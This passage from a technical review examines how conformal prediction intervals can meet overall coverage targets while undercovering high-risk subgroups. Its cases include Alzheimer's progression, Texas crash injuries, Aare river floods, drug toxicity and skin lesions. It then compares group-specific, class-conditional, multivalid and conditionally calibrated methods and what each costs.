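In the highest quarter, even the correct model has a coverage gap of 8 points, and the conformal intervals have a gap of 26. Most of the additional 18 points probably come from the absolute-error score, which gives every case an interval of the same width although large outcomes are harder to predict. A better score could therefore remove much of the gap, but not the 8 points that the correct model also has.

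Randahl and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of monthly deaths from armed conflict in each country. About 87% of the country-months had no deaths, while the deadliest 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. Across 1,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 92% of all country-months and 98% of those without deaths, but only 52% of those with deaths. Because they split the data without regard to month order, drift did not cause the low coverage.

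A good forecast can have low coverage among extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues compared a perfect forecaster with one who adds 2.5 to every forecast. The exaggerated forecasts had a larger average error overall (2.51 against 0.64) but a smaller one among the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). Checking forecasts only after extreme outcomes can therefore favor a forecaster who exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by their prediction and comparing each prediction with the average outcome in its group.

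That advice suits the evaluation of forecasters, but a flood authority also needs to know what share of floods its intervals would have contained. It can calculate this share and compare it with what correct intervals would achieve given the same information. In the river model, a perfect forecaster's central 90% intervals have 51% coverage at a level of 2, so coverage of 30% would mean that the authority's intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

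## Coverage measured in hazardous subgroups

Many tests of conformal prediction report a single coverage figure for all cases. Two studies from 2026, one of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease and one of drivers in road crashes, instead report the misses in each of the high-risk groups chosen before coverage was examined. There is much less evidence for most other hazards.

### People at high risk of Alzheimer's disease

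*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited forecasts of the progress of Alzheimer's disease in two research cohorts, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people). A model uses data from one baseline visit to forecast biological markers and cognitive test scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. It forecasts 26 measurements in ADNI and 7 in OASIS-3. A follow-up visit counts as covered only if every measurement at that visit falls within its prediction interval.

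The audit compared two forecasting models. JointFlow learns the joint distribution of all the measurements, while a latent ODE describes each person's course with a learned differential equation. The researchers split patients by nine attributes: APOE4 carrier status (APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's), number of APOE4 copies, sex, age, education, race, diagnosis, and severity on two clinical scales. For each attribute they fixed the highest-risk group in advance, except for sex, where they chose men by convention. They did not use diagnosis in OASIS-3, which leaves 17 pairs of cohort and attribute. With two models and two coverage targets, 90% and 95%, this gives 68 combinations.

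When everyone shared one threshold, overall coverage was on target, but coverage in groups defined by clinical risk (genes, diagnosis or severity) averaged 6.1 percentage points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average gap in demographic groups was 0.0 points. The table gives coverage for JointFlow with a 90% target. "Repaired" refers to a method that Zhong and colleagues propose.

| Cohort and group | Test visits | Common threshold | Group-specific threshold | Repaired |
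|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| ADNI, diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| ADNI, severe symptoms (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| ADNI, low cognitive score (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% |
| ADNI, aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| ADNI, non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| OASIS-3, two copies of APOE4 | 89 | 86.5% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
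| OASIS-3, at most 12 years of education | 226 | 85.8% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The contrast between clinical and demographic groups is less clear in the individual groups than in the averages. Under the common threshold, people aged 80 or over in ADNI had a larger coverage gap than people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The demographic average is zero because other groups, such as non-White patients in ADNI, had more coverage than they needed. For JointFlow in ADNI, the clinical groups had an average gap of only 2.0 points across the two targets, so much of the 6.1 points must come from the latent ODE or from OASIS-3. The clinical comparisons also share patients, since people with severe symptoms often have low cognitive scores too, so the interval around 6.1 is probably too narrow.

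A single row of the table is weak evidence. In the group with severe symptoms, the common threshold covered 33 of 40 visits, and the 90% target required 36. If true coverage were 90% and the visits were independent, a result this low would still occur about 10% of the time. One patient can also contribute up to three visits, which makes the effective sample smaller than 40.

Group-specific thresholds did much worse in the small groups because those groups had very few calibration scores. Each of the ten rounds of testing used about 73 people for calibration, and every group needed a separate threshold for each follow-up time. To keep the intervals finite for rare groups, Zhong and colleagues used the largest available score as the threshold. With two scores, for example, this gives an average coverage of only 67%. At the 95% target, the group-specific thresholds covered only 26 of 45 visits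 by people with two copies of APOE4.

The paper is inconsistent about how often each method failed. In the abstract, Zhong and colleagues attribute failures in 57 of the 68 combinations to population-level intervals, which use the common threshold. In the main text, they attribute the same 57 to "a standard recipe". Later, they report failure rates in high-risk groups of 44% for the common threshold and 71% for group-specific thresholds.

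The abstract's figure of 57 failures in 68 combinations cannot be right for the common threshold. The researchers count a failure when coverage is more than one point below target. With JointFlow, the common threshold avoided this in at least 17 of 34 combinations, so it can have failed in at most 51 of all 68. The 57 probably counts combinations in which at least one of the two standard methods failed. For JointFlow, that happened in at least 28 of 34, a similar proportion. The smaller figure of 44% is therefore the one to quote for an ordinary conformal method with a common threshold.

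### Pooling scores to repair small groups

Zhong and colleagues repair the thresholds in three steps.

1. Divide the patients into ten parts, and score each part with a model that did not train on it. For each test part, pool the scores from the other nine.
2. Calculate a separate threshold for each group from the pooled scores.
3. If a group's threshold is below the common one, use the common one instead.

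Pooling raises the average number of calibration visits per group and follow-up time from about 17 to about 78. For ADNI patients with severe symptoms and a 95% target, coverage was 87.5% with the common threshold, 72.5% with group-specific thresholds and 95.0% after the repair. A pooled common threshold gave only 85.0% coverage, because prediction errors are larger for this group than for other people. The repaired intervals were 1.6 times as wide as those from the pooled common threshold.

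Across the 17 cohort-attribute pairs, the repair raised coverage by an average of 4.3 percentage points over the common threshold (95% interval 2.3 to 6.4). These gains are empirical. The theory for pooled scores guarantees overall coverage of only about 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, although coverage is usually much higher in practice.

Some groups stayed below target. People with two copies of APOE4 had 93.3% coverage in both cohorts at the 95% target, and ADNI patients with low cognitive scores had 88.9% at the 90% target. In ADNI, each shortfall amounts to less than one visit, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a group's coverage was repaired.

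Coverage was worse for patients in two high-risk groups at once. Among APOE4 carriers with severe symptoms in ADNI, the pooled threshold covered 64% of visits at the 90% target, and the repair raised this to 86%. These percentages imply 22 test visits, of which 14 were covered before the repair and 19 after. At the 95% target, the repaired intervals covered 91%. This subgroup had about 12 calibration visits, fewer than the 19 needed for a guarantee at that level.

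### Motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers

In *CHOIR*, Rafe and Das (2026) used records of 4.04 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2023, with one randomly chosen driver per crash. The models predict which of five injury levels, from none to fatal, the police recorded. They trained the models on 60% of the crashes, calibrated them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 810,082.

Each driver went into the first of four groups that applied. The test data contained 8,530 motorcyclists, 10,335 drivers who had not used an available restraint, 91,805 drivers on rural roads with a limit of at least 55 miles per hour, and 699,412 others. Seven models were calibrated the same way, with a target of 90% coverage. The table gives results for four of the models. Set size is the average number of injury levels in the prediction set.

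| Model | Motorcyclists: coverage, common threshold | Motorcyclists: set size, own threshold | Unrestrained: coverage, common threshold | Unrestrained: set size, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit (a classical regression model) | 84.1% | 3.61 | 82.2% | 3.77 |
| DLCON (a neural network) | 86.8% | 3.55 | 89.0% | 3.58 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained model for tables) | 83.7% | 4.18 | 86.8% | 4.25 |
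| Gradient boosting with class balancing | 58.3% | 4.22 | 37.4% | 4.58 |

Overall coverage was about 90% for every model. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought coverage to between 89.8% and 90.7% in every group, with every model. When Rafe and Das re-split the calibration and test data 200 times, coverage never fell below 88% in any group. Even the smallest group had 8,386 calibration cases, so there was no shortage of data like the one that undermined group-specific thresholds in the Alzheimer's audit.

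Valid coverage for high-risk drivers required sets so large that they give little information. For drivers outside the three risk groups, the sets from six of the seven models contained about 1.4 injury levels on average. For motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers, the sets averaged between 3.5 and 4.6 of the five levels. A rule that ignores the data, listing all five levels 90% of the time and none otherwise, would average 4.5. Gradient boosting averaged 4.58 levels for unrestrained drivers, so its valid sets were no more informative than that rule's.

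Gradient boosting also has an unusually large coverage gap. Rafe and Das trained it with weights that make every injury level count equally, a common choice when severe crashes are the focus. The weighting raises the predicted probability of rare, severe injuries and makes the model's probabilities much less accurate. The 37.4% shows what can happen with this setting, but the other six models had gaps of less than 1 point to 8 points in these two groups.

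Coverage in these subgroups also depends on the nonconformity score. The table uses a score based on cumulative probabilities, which ensures that each set is an unbroken run of injury levels. With the simpler score of one minus the probability of the recorded level, DLCON with a common threshold covered 93.2% of motorcyclists and 92.1% of unrestrained drivers, both above target, and 99.7% of the sets were still unbroken runs. For the ordered logit, the simpler score raised coverage to 91.3% for motorcyclists but left it at 87.3% for unrestrained drivers.

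Separate thresholds for each injury level cannot replace thresholds by driver group. With the simpler score and the ordered logit, the injury-level thresholds left coverage of unrestrained drivers at 63.0%, although the average set for all drivers grew to 3.5 levels. A coverage guarantee for motorcyclists also does not guarantee coverage of fatal crashes. Rafe and Das offer a separate limit on fatal crashes whose prediction sets omit the fatal level, measured as a share of all crashes. Since about 0.31% of the test crashes were fatal, a limit of 0.1% would allow the sets to miss almost a third of the fatal crashes.

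All of this coverage is measured against the injury rating a police officer recorded. Rafe and Das cite a Wisconsin study that matched crash reports to medical records and found that the two injury ratings agreed in only about half of cases. The officer also records restraint use at the same time as the injury, so reporting habits may account for some of the gap among unrestrained drivers.

With gradient boosting and group thresholds from 2022 and 2023, coverage stayed between 89.2% and 90.9% in every group in 2024 and 2025. But with gradient boosting and a single statewide threshold, median coverage was only 66.3% across 54 counties left out of training and calibration, and the lowest values were in small rural counties. Because this test did not use group thresholds, it does not show how much of the low coverage came from differences between counties and how much from the failure in rural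 and high-risk groups.

### Extreme river flows

A flood authority doesn't know in advance which days will bring floods, but it can require very high coverage on all days. If floods occur on 0.1% of days, intervals with 99.99% coverage can miss at most 10% of them, by the bound m ≤ α/π. Finding a finite threshold at that level is difficult.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* addresses this problem using one-day-ahead forecasts of the Aare's flow in Bern. The forecasting models use rainfall at six sites and the flow upstream over the previous ten days. Each interval runs from zero to an upper limit, so every miss is a day when the flow exceeded that limit. The researchers calibrated the intervals on ten years of daily data starting in 1951 and tested them on the next 38 years, about 13,900 days. Because floods are seasonal, they gave more weight to calibration days from a similar time of year.

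Ordinary conformal calibration worked at the two lowest coverage levels tested, starting at 80%. At the next levels, its coverage was further from the target than that of the uncalibrated forecasts. At the two highest levels, including 99.99%, its intervals were infinite. With five or fewer years of calibration data, they were also infinite at 99.9%.

The proposed method replaces the highest calibration scores with a fitted curve. Extreme-value theory shows that, above a high enough level u, the tails of most distributions have nearly the same form,

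P(score > s) ≈ P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail, and ξ determines how slowly it thins out. The researchers take u as the 95th percentile of the scores and fit σ and ξ to the 5% above it. Solving for the score exceeded with probability α gives

threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1].

In an invented example, u is 20 cubic metres per second, σ is 10 and ξ is 0.2. The threshold for 99.99% coverage is then 143, but it would be 106 if ξ were 0.1 and 202 if ξ were 0.3. Ten years of daily scores would include about 180 above u, and even if those were independent, the standard error of the estimate of ξ would be about 0.09. Ten years of data are therefore barely enough to distinguish between thresholds that differ by a factor of two.

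For this reason, the method sets its limit at the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. To reach 99.99% coverage, it can use a 99.995% confidence interval for the score that 99.995% of cases stay below. A new score exceeds the limit only if the interval misses the true threshold or the score is among the highest 0.005%, and the chance of either is at most 0.01%.

On the Aare, this gave finite intervals at every level. Above 95%, where the method differs from ordinary calibration, every forecasting model had fewer misses than allowed. When the calibration period was varied between 3 and 15 years, coverage was on target in almost all cases.

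These results are encouraging, but they can't confirm 99.99% coverage. That target allows about 1.4 misses in 38 years, and even a record with no misses is compatible with a miss rate of 0.02%, twice the target. The method also loses the exact finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, because its confidence interval is reliable only if the fitted curve describes the tail well. The researchers left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on today's river. They also don't report coverage separately for flood days.

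### Malignant lesions, toxic chemicals, low blood sugar and near-collisions

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens et al., 2025) reports coverage by class on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma, the most dangerous.

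In contrast, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes coverage on photographs of skin and mouth lesions as relatively stable across subgroups, including lesion categories. The two studies used different methods, so both results may be right, but "relatively stable" is too vague to rule out a gap of several percentage points for malignant lesions. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) calibrated separately by skin type, but the darkest type made up only about 4% of its images, and coverage by skin type does not show how often the prediction sets miss a cancer.

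The largest gaps come from chemistry. With a 90% target, *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found that coverage of the rarer class fell as low as 38.9% on three unbalanced tasks, although overall coverage was on target. On ClinTox, a data set about drug toxicity in clinical trials, coverage of the rarer class was 4.2%. That class is probably the toxic one, in which case the prediction sets missed nearly every toxic drug. On a nearly balanced data set, the gap was only 0.6 points. The benchmark of fluorinated chemicals showed a similar gap for active compounds, but biological activity is not the same as toxicity.

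Larger toxicity projects have focused on measures other than coverage in hazardous subgroups. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, applied conformal prediction to more than 100 existing models of toxicity and other chemical properties and report that average coverage reached the target throughout. They recommend a separate threshold for each class when one class is much rarer, which suggests that they expect the average to hide gaps. Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, built prediction sets for 11 kinds of toxicity with a 95% target and report how many sets contain one label or two. They acknowledge that the coverage guarantee does not strictly apply, because they had already used the calibration data to select their model.

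A search of preprints found no measurement of conformal coverage during episodes of low blood sugar, though medical journals may contain one. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), which evaluates glucose forecasts, provides a suitable definition of an episode as three consecutive five-minute readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre. A researcher could calculate coverage for these readings from any set of forecasts with intervals. As with floods, the researcher should compare the result with the coverage that correct intervals would achieve.

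An equally narrow search found no coverage figures for near-collisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports overall coverage close to its 95% target after conformal calibration. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also reports overall coverage very close to its targets, but finds larger prediction errors in complex, interactive traffic. Near-collisions are probably more common in such traffic, so prediction regions that use one threshold for all traffic could well miss the true trajectory more often in near-collisions.

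### Comparing the hazards

The table collects coverage under a common threshold. A dash means that no figure was available.

| Hazard | Hazardous group | Target | Overall coverage | Coverage in the group | Cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (JointFlow, ADNI) | Severe symptoms | 90% | on target | 82.5% | 40 visits |
| Alzheimer's disease (JointFlow, OASIS-3) | Two copies of APOE4 | 90% | on target | 86.5% | 89 visits |
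| Road crashes (ordered logit) | Motorcyclists | 90% | 90.0% | 84.1% | 8,530 |
| Road crashes (ordered logit) | Unrestrained drivers | 90% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 10,335 |
| Road crashes (gradient boosting) | Unrestrained drivers | 90% | 89.9% | 37.4% | 10,335 |
| Drug toxicity (ClinTox) | Rarer class, probably toxic | 90% | – | 4.2% | – |
| Fluorinated chemicals | Biologically active | 90% | 87.0% | 36.3% | – |
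| Skin lesions | Melanoma | – | on target | below target | – |
| Floods on the Aare | Flood days | 99.99% | 100%, with infinite intervals | – | – |
| Low blood sugar | Low-glucose episodes | – | – | – | – |
| Traffic | Near-collisions | – | – | – | – |

The crash figures are by far the most precise. At 90% coverage, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 8,530 independent cases and 4.7 points with 40. The Alzheimer's gaps are therefore more convincing as a pattern across several groups than as estimates for any single group.

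All the measurements are retrospective. Rafe and Das used completed crash records, which include details that officers enter only after the crash, and do not claim the same coverage for predictions made when a report comes in. Members of the ADNI and OASIS-3 research cohorts may differ from patients at an ordinary memory clinic. None of these studies followed what happened when a doctor, driver or flood authority acted on a prediction set.

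Selective reporting could push the figures in either direction. A large gap strengthens the case for a proposed repair, so papers that propose one may feature the group with the largest gap. Fixing the groups in advance, as in the Alzheimer's and crash studies, limits this but leaves other choices open. For example, a looser definition of unrestrained drivers would have raised the 37.4% to 41.7%, and another model would have raised it much further. Conversely, gaps may go unnoticed in papers that report only overall coverage. The table is therefore good evidence that large gaps can occur even when average coverage is valid, but it doesn't show how common they are.

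## Methods that target subgroup coverage, and what they cost

The simplest way to raise coverage in a hazardous subgroup is to give that subgroup its own threshold. Group-specific calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the calibration set by group and runs the ordinary algorithm in each part. A new patient from group g gets the threshold calculated from that group's n_g scores. If the group's past and new members are exchangeable, the ranking argument works within the group and gives

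1 − α ≤ P(prediction set contains the truth, given group g) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_g + 1),

where the upper limit assumes no ties. The groups must not overlap, because each patient needs exactly one threshold, and the hospital has to define them before it looks at the calibration scores.

For the hospital with 10% complex patients, a common threshold of 2.7 days covered 93.4% of routine patients and 59.6% of complex ones. Separate thresholds of 2.3 and 6.9 days give both groups 90% coverage. The average threshold rises only from 2.72 to 2.76 days because the intervals for routine patients get slightly shorter, but the interval for a complex patient becomes 2.5 times as long. A hospital that reports only average width would miss this increase.

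### A separate threshold for each label

Staff know before a prediction whether a patient is complex, but not whether a head scan shows a haemorrhage. Class-conditional calibration handles this by testing each candidate label against its own threshold.

1. Divide the calibration cases by true label, and calculate a threshold for each label.
2. For a new case, calculate the score of every candidate label.
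3. Keep each label whose score is no larger than its own threshold.

The method compares each candidate label's score with the scores of past cases that had that label. The prediction set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever label is true. The target can also differ between labels, so a hospital can require 99% coverage for haemorrhages and 90% for everything else.

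In an invented example, 5% of scans show a haemorrhage. A model reduces each scan to a risk rating. Ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 both for scans with a haemorrhage and for scans without one, but average 2 points higher for those with one. The score is one minus the model's probability for the label. The model's probabilities are accurate, and there are enough calibration cases to fix every threshold precisely.

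| Thresholds | Coverage, haemorrhage | Coverage, no haemorrhage | Other patients whose set lists a haemorrhage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 90% target | 9% | 94% | 0.04% | 0.92 |
| Separate, 90% for both labels | 90% | 90% | 24% | 1.14 |
| Separate, 95% for haemorrhage | 95% | 90% | 36% | 1.26 |
| Separate, 99% for haemorrhage | 99% | 90% | 63% | 1.51 |

The common threshold meets its coverage target while missing nine in ten haemorrhages. Separate thresholds fix this, but at 99% coverage the prediction sets include haemorrhage for most patients who don't have one. Only a model that better distinguishes scans with a haemorrhage from those without can reduce these false alarms without missing more haemorrhages.

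Class-conditional sets are also easy to misread. With 90% targets for both labels, 13% of patients get a set that contains only "haemorrhage", and about 71% of those patients don't have a haemorrhage. The guarantee is about how often patients with a given condition get a set that includes it, but a doctor looking at a set wants to know how often patients with that set have the condition.

When there are hundreds of labels, many have too few calibration cases for their own threshold. Ding and colleagues therefore pool labels whose scores have similar distributions, but this gives up the exact coverage guarantee for each label.

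### Groups that overlap

Groups can overlap, since a patient can be over 80 and also in ward A. One solution is to calculate a threshold for each group and use the largest that applies, but this produces too much coverage in most groups. In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) instead calculate an adjustment for each group. A patient's threshold is a starting value plus the adjustments for all the groups the patient belongs to.

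The method chooses the adjustments by quantile regression, which minimises the total "pinball loss" over the calibration cases. For a score s and a threshold t, the loss is

(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) otherwise.

At a 90% target, the regression's loss is 0.9 for a score one unit above its threshold and 0.1 for a score one unit below. Suppose 100 calibration patients are over 80, and 15 of them have scores above their thresholds. Raising this group's adjustment by a tiny amount ε reduces the loss by 15 × 0.9ε = 13.5ε for those 15 patients and increases it by 85 × 0.1ε = 8.5ε for the other 85, so the regression keeps raising it. The two changes balance when 10 scores are above their thresholds. When the total loss is at its minimum, they balance for every group at once, even if the groups overlap.

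The coverage guarantee for listed groups does not extend to combinations of those groups. Suppose the hospital lists patients over 80, younger patients, ward A and ward B, with 100 patients in each combination of age and ward. If the prediction sets cover 80% of older patients in ward A, 80% of younger patients in ward B, and all other patients, coverage is 90% in each of the four listed groups. To get the guarantee for older patients in ward A, the hospital has to list them as a separate group.

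Jung and colleagues also developed an iterative version with a stricter aim, multivalid coverage, which requires coverage to be right among the members of a group who receive the same threshold. This prevents a method from reaching 90% coverage in a group by mixing sets that contain everything with empty ones. The algorithm rounds all thresholds to a grid, finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest coverage error (giving more weight to common combinations), and shifts the threshold for those cases. It repeats these steps until the remaining errors are small.

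In simulations with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration cases, the regression kept coverage very close to 90% in every group, and the iterative version was off by at most about one percentage point. A single threshold for all groups gave too little coverage in noisy groups, while the largest threshold gave too much in nearly all groups. Results were similar for predicting incomes from US Census data, with groups defined by race and sex.

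The theory for the iterative version is much weaker than these results. Its worst-case theorem guarantees that a single calibration set will work with high probability, but only if the set is enormous. With 20 groups and a tolerance that would still allow coverage errors of 30 percentage points, the required size is more than five trillion cases. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the large constant and point out that the algorithm stops much sooner than the worst case, after about 46 corrections in the simulations. The case for using the method at realistic sample sizes therefore depends on experiments.

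### Balancing the misses under chosen functions

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès extend the regression and give it an exact guarantee. The user chooses a class of functions f of the input, and the method aims for

E[f(X)(1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the class.

Here 1{covered} is 1 if the prediction set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target, each hit contributes +0.1 × f(X) and each miss contributes −0.9 × f(X), and these contributions must average to zero.

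If f is 1 for everyone, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for members of group G and 0 for everyone else, the expectation becomes

P(G) × [P(covered, given G) − (1 − α)] = 0,

so coverage in G is exactly 1 − α. Other functions need not define groups. A function equal to 2.5 for complex patients and 0.625 for routine ones describes the hospital's takeover of the specialist ward, and the condition then guarantees 90% coverage after that shift. Weighted conformal prediction handles one known covariate shift at a time, while this method handles every shift in the class with the same sets. If the class contained every possible function, the condition would require coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee with useful sets.

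The algorithm treats the new case like one of the calibration cases.

1. Fill in a candidate answer for the new case and calculate its score.
2. Run the quantile regression on all n + 1 scores, with a threshold that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions.
3. Keep the candidate if its score is no larger than the fitted threshold at the new case's input.

If the only function is a constant, this method is split conformal prediction. At the minimum, hits and misses balance under every f across the n + 1 cases. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so hits and misses also balance for the new case on average. Jung and colleagues leave the new case out of the regression, which breaks this symmetry. In simulations by Gibbs and co-authors, that version's coverage was clearly too low when there was one function for every 10 to 20 calibration cases. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage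 in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a variant of the group regression that includes the new case and then applies an ordinary conformal threshold to the adjusted scores.

The balance is not quite exact, because the fitted threshold passes exactly through some of the scores, and step 3 counts those cases as hits. Without ties, coverage in group G therefore lies between 1 − α and

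1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

For 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group with a 10% share, the excess is at most 2 points. With 1,000 cases the limit is 20 points, which is uninformative at a 90% target because coverage can't exceed the target by more than 10 points. To make the condition hold exactly, the method has to decide at random whether to keep answers whose scores equal the fitted threshold. Two patients with identical records could then receive different sets, which would be hard to explain in a clinic, so a user may prefer the version with slightly too much coverage.

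Like the guarantee for split conformal prediction, this one is an average over calibration sets, so one hospital's coverage in a small group may still be well below 90%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that users typically don't know which functions they need, and that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets too large to be useful.

### Groups that nobody has named

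If the user can't list the groups in advance, a method can try to recognise the cases where the model is likely to fail. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, look for confident mistakes by combining the model's confidence in its top label with a trust score. The trust score is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case with a label other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest training case with the predicted label. A score of 0.5 means the nearest case with another label is half as far away as the nearest case with the predicted label, which suggests the prediction may be wrong.

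They then ran the regression of Gibbs and co-authors, using powers and products of confidence and trust as the functions. To measure the effect, they divided the test images into cells by confidence and trust, and averaged the distance between each cell's coverage and the 90% target. "Long-tail" data sets have a few common labels and many rare ones.

| Image data set | Average distance from 90%, common threshold | With confidence and trust | Set size, common threshold | With confidence and trust |
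|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 points | 4.4 points | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tail | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 points | 4.4 points | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tail | 5.6 points | 1.7 points | 43.5 | 37.1 |

Coverage became more even on all four data sets, but the effect on prediction set size varied widely. Prediction sets became smaller on one data set and five times as large on ImageNet, so Kaur and colleagues understate the increase when they write that the sets are not significantly larger.

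They are also wrong to claim that separate terms for bands of confidence and bands of trust guarantee coverage in every combination of the two. As with age and ward, the sum of the separate terms doesn't contain a term for the combination. The polynomials they use in practice don't contain the bands either, so the more even coverage is only an experimental finding.

On photographs of 114 skin conditions, the method raised the lowest coverage for any skin type from 86% to 87% without using skin-type labels, while the average prediction set grew from 27 to 30 conditions. The standard error is about one point, so the gain in coverage may be due to chance. Group-specific calibration, which did use the labels, left the lowest coverage at 86%.

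Local weighting gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (Zhang and Candès, 2026) reviews methods that measure resemblance by the distance between inputs. With dozens of input variables, even the nearest calibration cases can be far away. The new case then holds most of the weight, and its prediction set becomes infinite.

Zhang and Candès treat two cases as similar if the model makes similar errors on them, even if their inputs are very different. Their method learns clusters from the nonconformity scores and estimates each case's probability of belonging to each cluster. It then draws cluster labels at random from the new case's probabilities and weights each calibration case by how likely the same labels would be if drawn from that case's own probabilities.

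Suppose there is an easy and a hard cluster, and five draws from a new patient's cluster probabilities give "hard" four times and "easy" once. A calibration patient with an 80% probability of being in the hard cluster gets weight 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013, or 64 times less. The method guarantees coverage given the results of the draws. It uses draws because the exact cluster probabilities could identify the new patient uniquely, and no method can guarantee useful sets for a single patient.

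In 200 tests on violent crime rates in US communities, a common threshold had about 80% coverage in the worst slice of the data. A slice contains the communities for which some weighted sum of the inputs falls in a given range. The regression of Gibbs and co-authors, a randomised form of local weighting, and the new method all came close to the 90% target, but only the new method kept intervals about as long as those from a common threshold. A hazardous subgroup that the clusters don't pick out still has no guarantee of its own, so the hospital should name the groups it knows to be at risk.

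### Twelve groups in a survey

Surveys rarely have thousands of cases in every group, as the crash records did. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how positively 4,591 US adults viewed the future impact of AI, on a five-point scale. They combined four categories of race and ethnicity with three levels of education to form 12 groups, and randomly split the respondents into training, calibration and test sets 100 times. The smallest group averaged 32 calibration cases and the largest averaged 355.

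Besides common and group-specific thresholds, they tried a regularised threshold that pulls each group's threshold towards the common one. In a group with n calibration cases, the group's own threshold has a weight of n/(n + 50), which is 47% for 45 cases. The regularised threshold has no coverage guarantee. The table gives results for gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate of their four models, with a 90% target and survey weights that make the sample represent the US population.

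| Threshold | Overall coverage | Lowest average coverage in any group | Average difference between best and worst group in one split | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90.5% | 86.7% | 13.5 points | 3.24 |
| Group-specific | 90.8% | 89.7% | 14.7 points | 3.28 |
| Regularised | 90.6% | 89.5% | 13.3 points | 3.25 |

The third column suggests that group-specific thresholds improved coverage where it was lowest. Averaged over the splits, coverage for Black college graduates, the group with the least coverage, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, and no group remained more than 0.3 points below the target. Rafe and Das instead conclude from the last two columns that the thresholds made things worse, since both the sets and the difference between groups grew.

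The difference in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups within a split is a poor measure because most of it is noise. In a test group of 45 people, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points even if true coverage is 90%. With 12 groups of these sizes, chance alone would typically put the best and worst more than 10 points apart. Group-specific thresholds add more noise because each depends on a small calibration sample. The difference can therefore grow even while every group's average coverage moves closer to the target or above it. Rafe and Das point out that their measure serves a different purpose from the guarantee.

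Their warning about small groups still matters to anyone who can calibrate only once, because a group's coverage with one small calibration set may be far from its average over 100 splits. Group-specific thresholds also made the sets for Black college graduates 0.44 labels larger, compared with 0.16 for regularised thresholds, which achieved nearly the same lowest coverage. The regularised version looks like the better choice for groups of this size, although the regularisation weight of 50 was tested on only one survey. Using the survey weights to calculate the group thresholds did not help, and increased the difference in coverage between the best and worst groups to 17.7 points.

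### Equal coverage and equal benefit

In 2020, Yaniv Romano and co-authors proposed equalised coverage as a fairness standard. They argued that prediction sets should be equally reliable for every protected group, so that a decision-maker can accurately judge how uncertain the model is about each person. If a model predicts one group less accurately, its sets for that group will be larger, and the decision-maker can see this and allow for it. In their medical example, equalising coverage increased the difference in set size between groups.

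Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether people can use such sets well. They recruited 600 participants online and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant either named the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, named the occupation described in a short biography, or identified the emotion in a voice recording.

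For each task, 50 people worked without help, and three groups of 50 saw prediction sets along with the stated 90% coverage. The sets came from a common threshold, group-specific thresholds, or "average-k", a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds, for a total of 30,000 responses.

The researchers measured the benefit as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.4 means that the odds of a correct answer were 40% higher than without help. They divided the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least, so a result of 1 means equal benefit. The photograph task compared four age categories, one of them "unknown", and the other tasks compared women and men.

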